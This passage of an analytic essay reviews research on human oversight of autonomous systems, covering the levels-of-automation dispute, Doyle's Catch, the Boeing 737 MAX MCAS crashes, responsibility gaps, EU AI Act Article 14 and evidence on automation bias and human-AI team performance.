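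In its discussion of responsibility, the task force estimated that automatic takeoff and landing could cut the Predator's operating costs by 30%. The drone would handle these short-term tasks, and the crew could concentrate on the mission. The task force also listed signs that responsibility had gone wrong, such as units passing risk or blame to one another. It wrote that the remedy required designing autonomy "according to new laws of responsible robotics", and cited the 2009 essay. It cited the essay again in arguing that the debate over functional morality distracted people from operational morality.

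The task force gave no staffing or cost figures for the other two trade-offs, plans and impact. For plans, one warning sign is a crew that realizes its plan no longer fits, improvises a new one and overlooks an important constraint. For impact, the main danger is the work of coordination. If a commander spreads work over many drones, people have to keep track of them all, and the extra staff can cancel out the savings. A commander who centralizes too much ends up micromanaging. Bradshaw and colleagues similarly argued that automation, which is supposed to free up attention, also gives people more activities to follow.

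The Defense Science Board report gives no sources for its drone figures, so they are better as illustrations than as measurements. The framework also gives designers no method for scoring a trade-off. The task force called for a formal measure of brittleness. Without one, designers can't say how much resilience they have lost by gaining efficiency.

### The dispute over levels

Researchers continued to work on levels of autonomy after the report. In 2018 a human-factors journal devoted a special issue to how people interact with automation, and David Kaber, an industrial engineer who had helped develop one of the scales, wrote the lead paper. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes how he began by listing criticisms of levels but wanted to keep and improve them. He proposed more detailed scales that would describe how people respond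 at each level, including when something goes wrong.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, replied in the same issue. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they wrote that Kaber wanted to keep levels because they are handy and because designers shouldn't give up the best tool researchers have until there is a replacement. Kaber also pointed out that SAE, the engineering body that sets standards for cars, had adopted a six-level scale for automated driving.

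Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that levels could predict how people would perform in complex work. The main evidence for such predictions was a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments, which found that more automation improves routine performance but makes people do worse when the automation fails. Only four of the experiments used participants who weren't students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning compared these four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear operators. The correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance on the main task was about −0.8 in one study, 1 in another and 0 in the other three. In their own experiment, operators' awareness of the situation rose with automation.

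This only weakly supports levels, but it isn't strong evidence against them. The method ranked results by whether they differed significantly, so a correlation of 0 may only mean that an experiment was too small to detect a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves had doubts about the ranking method.

Their examples from industry are more persuasive. A US aviation working group found that several airlines had first defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. The airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in many combinations. They revised their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. In 2014 a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger asked a workshop on automated drilling whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody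 said yes. Jamieson and Skraaning also noted that SAE's scale for cars left out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both affect how a car moves.

By 2019 the two sides were closer than the dispute suggests. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) recommended using levels in the early stages to sketch which jobs could go to people and which to machines. For later stages he suggested other methods as well, including one that maps how people and machines depend on each other. He also acknowledged that SAE's levels did not address safety.

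Levels seem reasonable for a first sketch, or as a label for whether drivers must watch the road. The task force's objection to using them as a roadmap still stands. But nobody in this exchange showed that the task force's own framework predicts how people will perform, which is the test Jamieson and Skraaning set for levels. Jamieson and Skraaning also warned researchers against fixing on any single idea, such as teamwork.

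### What the Pentagon did with the framework

*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing on the Pentagon's autonomy research, began with the task force's definition, almost word for word, and its recommendation to adopt the three views. Bornstein led the group that coordinated this research, so the ideas had reached people with some influence over it. But the briefing does not show that every program was required to work through the five trade-offs, or that any program did.

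The Pentagon also kept its goal of using more autonomy. In 2014 it ordered a second Defense Science Board study. Zenko's *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems* quotes the instructions, which were to study what it would take to enable "greater operational use of autonomy across all warfighting domains".

The Pentagon issued a separate directive on weapons in November 2012. According to the second study's summary, quoted in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), the directive didn't prohibit the development of lethal autonomous weapons but required much more rigorous review and approval. The version reissued in January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It distinguishes weapons that can select and engage targets on their own from those that engage only targets an operator has selected.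 Classifying weapons by who performs one function, target selection, is closer to the task force's approach than rating the whole machine on a single scale.

### Coordination cost in later work

Murphy described a similar bottleneck in the response to the 2021 collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida. Rescuers made about 600 drone flights, and by her account flying was easier than processing and sharing the data. As with the Predator, collecting more images left people with more work to do before anyone could use them. Surfside is a single case, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to the military.

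IJtsma and Hargis used their modeling tool to estimate the coordination overhead between an operator and a semi-autonomous ground robot that crosses a debris field at a nuclear plant. The robot drives and chooses its next waypoint, while the operator aims the camera. Either can locate obstacles, work out the robot's position or plan the path.

They first compared ways of dividing the three shared jobs. Their measure, modularity, is higher when closely connected jobs belong to the same party, and a higher score should mean less coordination. The score was highest, at 0.082, when the operator did all three jobs, or when the operator located obstacles and worked out the robot's position while the robot planned the path. It was lowest, at −0.163, when the operator only planned the path and the robot did the other two jobs. In that case the operator depends on the robot for the information behind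 the plan and the robot depends on the operator for the plan, though it might seem natural for the person to think and the machine to sense. A scale of levels doesn't capture how the amount of coordination depends on which jobs the machine takes as well as how many.

IJtsma and Hargis then simulated the drive with a maximum age for the planned path. If the limit is 20 seconds and the path is 25 seconds old when the robot needs its next waypoint, someone has to update the path first, and perhaps the obstacle map before that. They ran 135 simulations, combining 15 age limits from 0 to 70 seconds with nine look-ahead distances from 2.5 to 20 meters. In each run, they counted how often the operator or the robot used information that the other had last updated. If the robot entered an unsafe area, they took that as a sign that the information was too old.

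Looking further ahead allowed the operator and robot to update the plan less often. For example, a robot moving at 0.5 meters per second needs a new plan every 10 seconds if each plan covers 5 meters, and every 20 seconds if each covers 10 meters. In the simulation, each look-ahead distance had a minimum number of exchanges, below which the robot strayed into debris. Exchanges beyond that minimum gave the operator and robot extra work for little benefit. IJtsma and Hargis concluded that designers should help operators plan further ahead, and give them extra support when smoke or darkness makes that impossible.

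The count of exchanges does not measure how hard each one is, and a longer plan may take more thought. The simulated operator and robot also acted instantly and never made mistakes. IJtsma and Hargis argue that a strategy that is difficult even under these conditions will certainly be difficult in practice. This is mostly right, but each run kept the look-ahead distance and age limit fixed. A skilled operator would adjust both along the way and might rescue a strategy that failed in the simulation. A strategy that was easy in the simulation may also be hard for real people.

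The results cover one robot, one operator and one kind of task. IJtsma and Hargis suggest comparing the decisions designers make with and without the tool, but leave that experiment to future work.

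## Human oversight since 2013: authority, surprise and blame

Unlike the operator in IJtsma and Hargis's simulation, real people have to work out what a machine is doing before they can correct it. Much of Woods's later work is about why they often can't work this out.

### What an overseer needs

In *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, Woods (2015) listed the questions operators ask about automation: what it is doing, why, what it will do next, how to stop it, and why it won't let them do what they need to do. He set these beside the explanations developers give when people and automation fail to coordinate, including "System performed as designed" and "Erratic human behavior". The first explanation may well be true, but a system can meet its specification and still leave its operator unable to answer any of those questions.

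The questions come down to whether the operator can see what the machine is doing and will do next, has enough time to respond, and has the authority to do so. The earlier the operator can see what the machine will do, the more time there is to respond. If a robot displays a planned turn four seconds before making it, an operator who takes three seconds to notice and react has a second to spare. The same operator would be three seconds late if the robot displayed the turn only as it began.

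Authority requires more than permission, because a supervisor with every right to override a machine may still fail if the controls are too weak or too slow. Woods calls the worst combination "strong silent automation", a phrase Bradshaw and colleagues adopted. Such a machine can do a great deal by itself but gives people few signals to help them predict or redirect it.

### Doyle's Catch

Problems of this kind rarely appear in a demonstration. In 2016 Woods gave the name Doyle's Catch to the gap between demonstrating that a system works and building one robust enough for real use. John Doyle, a control engineer, had described the background with David Alderson in 2010. The encyclopedia entry *Doyle's catch* quotes Woods as saying that simulation and rapid prototyping have made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything", if conditions are idealized enough.

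Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs in clear air and 1 of every 5 in heavy dust. A team that demonstrates it 100 times in clear air has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If a tenth of real jobs involve heavy dust, the robot will fail in about 2% of all jobs, roughly 20 times the rate in clear air, and more demonstrations in clear air won't reveal this.

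Recent engineering papers describe the same difficulty. *From Abstraction to Reality* (2025), on DARPA's plans for moving robots from simulation into the field, notes that simulated sensors may miss real lighting and weather, and that simulated events are often too predictable, which makes planning software overconfident. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds that most deployed systems still work under significant constraints. One example is a maintenance robot that works inside a fenced solar farm. Fencing the site is a reasonable response to Doyle's Catch because it makes the world more like the demonstration, but rescue teams can't control a disaster site this way.

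*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends building up evidence in stages. Engineers would begin with recorded or simulated data, then run the hardware with harmless materials, and then let experts supervise limited procedures with stopping rules fixed in advance. Next they would deliberately introduce faults, such as conflicting sensor readings, and only afterwards let the machine run unattended for longer. Demonstrations usually leave out the fault stage, and even that stage covers only faults that somebody thought of. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods complained that people have played down brittleness since the 1980s by expecting the next advance to remove it.

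Doyle's Catch is a warning about the limits of what a successful demonstration proves, and it applies equally to machines that later work well. It gives no estimate of how large the gap will be for a particular machine.

### Two crashes

In 2024 Woods and Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist at Griffith University in Australia, analyzed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They called the pattern "wrong, strong and silent", in which automation acts with great authority on an incorrect model of the world and the people in charge can see very little of what it is doing.

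The automation was MCAS, software that Boeing had added to push the nose down if it rose too steeply. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS responded as if the aircraft were pitching up, although its attitude was normal.

MCAS forced the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The pilots could pull back on the control column, which moves a hinged surface called the elevator, but Dekker and Woods described the software as twice as strong as the pilot. It also moved the stabilizer faster than the pilots could counter with the electric switches on the column. It could stop after 10 seconds but would start again 5 seconds later, pushing the nose down for 40 seconds of every minute for as long as the false reading lasted.

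The crew of the first aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610, did not know that MCAS existed because Boeing had left it out of the manuals and the training. The pilots could tell that the nose kept dropping, but no display identified the system responsible, and they had no instructions for stopping it. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, connect this to Boeing's insistence that pilots of earlier 737s should need no new training. MCAS was meant to smooth out differences between the old and new models. An alert that should have shown when the aircraft's angle sensors disagreed did not work on about 80% of the fleet. A working alert would have given the crew a clue, though it would not have identified MCAS.

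By the time of the second crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, pilots had a recommended procedure, which was to switch off the electric motor that moved the stabilizer and turn the stabilizer back by hand with a wheel. But MCAS had already put the aircraft into a fast dive, and the force of the air on the stabilizer was too great for the crew to overcome by hand. The only other way to move it was to switch the motor back on, which reactivated MCAS and pushed the nose down again. Unlike the first crew, who could not see what the machine was doing, the second crew had a way to switch it off but lacked the physical control to recover afterward.

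Boeing's engineers counted only the control software as MCAS and treated the sensor, the alerts and the crew's controls as separate, so many people could claim that the automation had not failed. Dekker and Woods regarded this as a common mistake about where a system ends, and the case is a good reason to judge the whole joint system.

A simpler reading is that Boeing should have had the software compare two sensors. That would probably have prevented both crashes. Dekker and Woods objected that such fixes treat each accident as an isolated design error, and wanted companies to test for misbehaving automation as a top-level hazard. Both remedies make sense, because a second sensor protects against one kind of bad input, while stronger controls would help the crew whatever the cause. But two flights chosen because they crashed cannot show how often powerful automation causes accidents compared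 with how often it prevents them.

### Responsibility without authority

The 737 MAX pilots were responsible for their passengers, but other people had decided how much power the software would have. Woods warned in his 2015 slides that autonomy creates gaps between responsibility and authority. In the double-bind he described in 1985, the user could at least reject the machine's solution, which the 737 MAX crews could not reliably do.

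Such gaps are easy to miss afterwards, because an investigator can usually find something the operator might have done differently. In slides published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022), Woods said that organizations attribute poor responses to breakdowns to people failing to follow the rules for their roles. He called this explanation wrong on empirical, technical and theoretical grounds. The second crash is a clear counterexample, because the recommended procedure did not work at the speed of the dive.

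In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different gap, which he called the responsibility gap. He argued that when a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its operator may be able to predict what it will do, so neither can fairly be held responsible. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If a weapon chose its own targets and committed what would be a war crime, the programmers could say they had warned that it was unpredictable, and the commander could say that nobody could have controlled the choice. Punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

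Elish (2019) wrote about human operators who get too much of the blame. She called such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator had little control over the system but takes the moral and legal impact, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of her cases is a safety driver whose job was to monitor the systems of Uber's self-driving test car and take over in an emergency. The car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

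Matthias and Sparrow described cases where nobody seems to deserve the blame, and Elish described cases where the wrong person is blamed. Woods's gap between responsibility and authority exists before any accident, so designers can look for it by asking what a person could do to change each outcome they must answer for.

Murphy and Woods have a good reply to the responsibility gap. Its premise, as Bradshaw and colleagues put it, is that only people are held responsible for consequences and only people decide how much authority to give a machine. If engineers know that a machine may behave unpredictably, somebody can be asked to justify the decision to deploy it. In the 737 MAX case, people chose to rely on one sensor and to leave MCAS out of the manuals, and they can be held to account for those choices without any special theory of responsibility.

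The reply is weaker when everyone has been careful. Suppose a company tests a learning robot thoroughly, limits where it can go and trains its staff, but the robot still injures someone in a way no competent engineer would have foreseen. The company can pay compensation, and Murphy and Woods's view explains why it should have to give an account. But Matthias and Sparrow were asking about blame, and a company can pay for harm without being to blame for it. Murphy and Woods also offer no rule to stop a company from putting a poorly equipped operator in the crumple zone and calling that person the responsible human.

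### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Lawmakers can try to close Woods's gap by requiring that overseers have real control. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. It covers some of an overseer's needs better than others.

| An overseer needs | What Article 14 asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A view of the machine | People can understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, detect anomalies and interpret its output | Whether they can see what it will do next |
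| Time to act | Nothing explicit | How much warning is enough |
| Authority to act | People can override or reverse its output, and can stop it in a safe state | Whether they can undo physical effects that have already begun |

A court might interpret "effectively" as requiring enough time for human oversight. The phrase about a safe state also requires more than a way to stop the software. The Act did not apply to the 737 MAX, but a switch that left an aircraft diving would not meet that standard.

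Article 14 deals mainly with what providers build. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide from the company Compliance Kit, notes that Article 26 separately requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. That comes close to Woods's concern, although formal authority won't help an employee who expects trouble for every unnecessary stop. Article 14 also ties the strength of oversight partly to a system's "level of autonomy", an idea that the 2012 task force wanted the Pentagon to abandon.

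None of these duties applies yet. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

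Many robots may never come under Article 14 directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the amendment excludes machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the requirements will appear only in the Machinery Regulation, for which the European Commission is still to write health and safety rules. Robots sold as machinery will therefore probably depend on those rules, which could suit moving machines better, for instance by specifying how quickly an operator must be able to stop one.

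### When human monitoring fails

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A good deal of evidence suggests that awareness is not enough. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues reviewed decades of research in 2019 and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that training does little to reduce it.

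They distinguished several causes, building on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. A machine may work too fast or in too complicated a way for a person to check. People cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. They come to trust a machine that is usually right, and their own skills fade when they no longer use them. As a result, a fairly reliable machine can be more dangerous to supervise than a less reliable one.

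In an invented example, machine A makes 10 serious errors in 1,000 decisions, and its wary supervisor catches 90% of them, so one gets through. Machine B makes only 2, but its supervisor has relaxed and catches 40%, so an average of 1.2 get through. Machine C makes 0.2, so even unsupervised it lets through fewer errors than either of the others.

Zerilli and his colleagues therefore advised against using a machine for high-stakes decisions, with few exceptions, unless it is significantly better than a human expert. They preferred to split the work so that people do an absorbing part of it and machines do only what they can do almost perfectly. They also thought people should sometimes be barred from interfering with the machine's part. Murphy and Woods had similarly accepted limits on a pilot's overrides, but Zerilli and his colleagues went further, holding that better displays cannot make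 someone a good passive monitor.

The experience of Tesla drivers supports Murphy and Woods. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the company's then-president, who described missing highway exits while testing its Autopilot system because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Soon afterwards, a driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part, and in 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more alerts and controls. Kahn and colleagues thought it unclear whether these would work.

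Woods could correctly answer that the alerts were about the driver's hands, and that the car gave no warning about the trailer because its software had not recognized it. But this also shows the limit of designing for visibility, because a machine cannot warn of a danger it hasn't detected. It might still show how little of the road ahead its software has identified with confidence.

A second body of evidence challenges the standard that Woods proposed in 1985, that a person and a machine together should outperform either alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07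 to 0.39). If results follow a bell curve, a typical combination would score at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results alone.

Adding the AI helped when people were better than it at a task, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better. Combining the two lowered performance in tasks that involved making decisions and worked significantly better in tasks that involved creating something. As machines improve, there will be more decisions where adding a person makes the result worse.

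This is serious evidence against assuming that a human check improves results. It doesn't refute the joint-systems view, which has always allowed for bad combinations. Sorkin and Woods had found in the 1980s that a human and a machine together could do worse than the machine alone. The newer experiments also mostly measured average performance on set tasks, whereas Woods's case for human involvement rests on rare events that nobody planned for. But if people are there for rare events, somebody should measure how often they rescue the system when one occurs, and the case studies Woods relies on don't provide that number.

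People can also miss the event. Woods (2017), in *Autonomy and Resilience*, recounts how an astronaut returned from a spacewalk in July 2013 with between half a liter and a liter of water in his helmet. The crew decided that a drink bag had leaked, and the ground team accepted this without further investigation. In fact the suit had failed, and on the next spacewalk the helmet filled again and he nearly drowned. Woods blames schedule pressure and an organization used to small leaks, and he proposes changing those conditions. But the people involved were sensitive to context and had a stake in the outcome, and they still kept acting on a wrong model of the situation, much as a literal-minded machine does.

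### Which premises from 2009 still hold?

The 2009 case against Asimov's laws rested partly on robots' poor perception, and robots of the time were not much better at understanding speech. Neither limitation still holds in general. AI systems can now follow ordinary language and describe pictures, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* reports that language-directed systems are gaining more ways to act physically, in robotics and in laboratories.

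Reliable perception in difficult places remains a problem. *From Abstraction to Reality* warns that a robot trained in simulation may fail to recognize objects that are damaged, partly hidden or in unfamiliar light, as they often are in a collapsed building. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* includes a firefighting drone that has real operational functions but whose perception is still uncertain, even in simplified settings.

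Understanding speech helps a robot follow the rule on roles that Murphy and Woods proposed. The robot can ask a stranger who they are, explain why it is refusing an order, or pass a plea for help to its operator. It still has to establish whether the stranger is telling the truth.

Better robot perception also weakens Murphy and Woods's practical case against Asimov's laws, which was that robots couldn't follow them. But even if robots could, that wouldn't be a reason to hold them morally responsible. Murphy and Woods's argument about accountability depends on who decides to deploy a robot and who has to explain the results, and better perception doesn't change either.

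Literal-mindedness is the hardest premise to judge. A machine that handles language well is less likely to misread an order as crudely as Wiener feared, but it may still be unable to tell that its model of the world is wrong. Engineers can reduce this problem too, by cross-checking sensors or making the robot stop and ask when it is unsure. Each improvement leaves fewer surprises for the human overseer, who then gets less practice at handling them and has more reason to stop watching.
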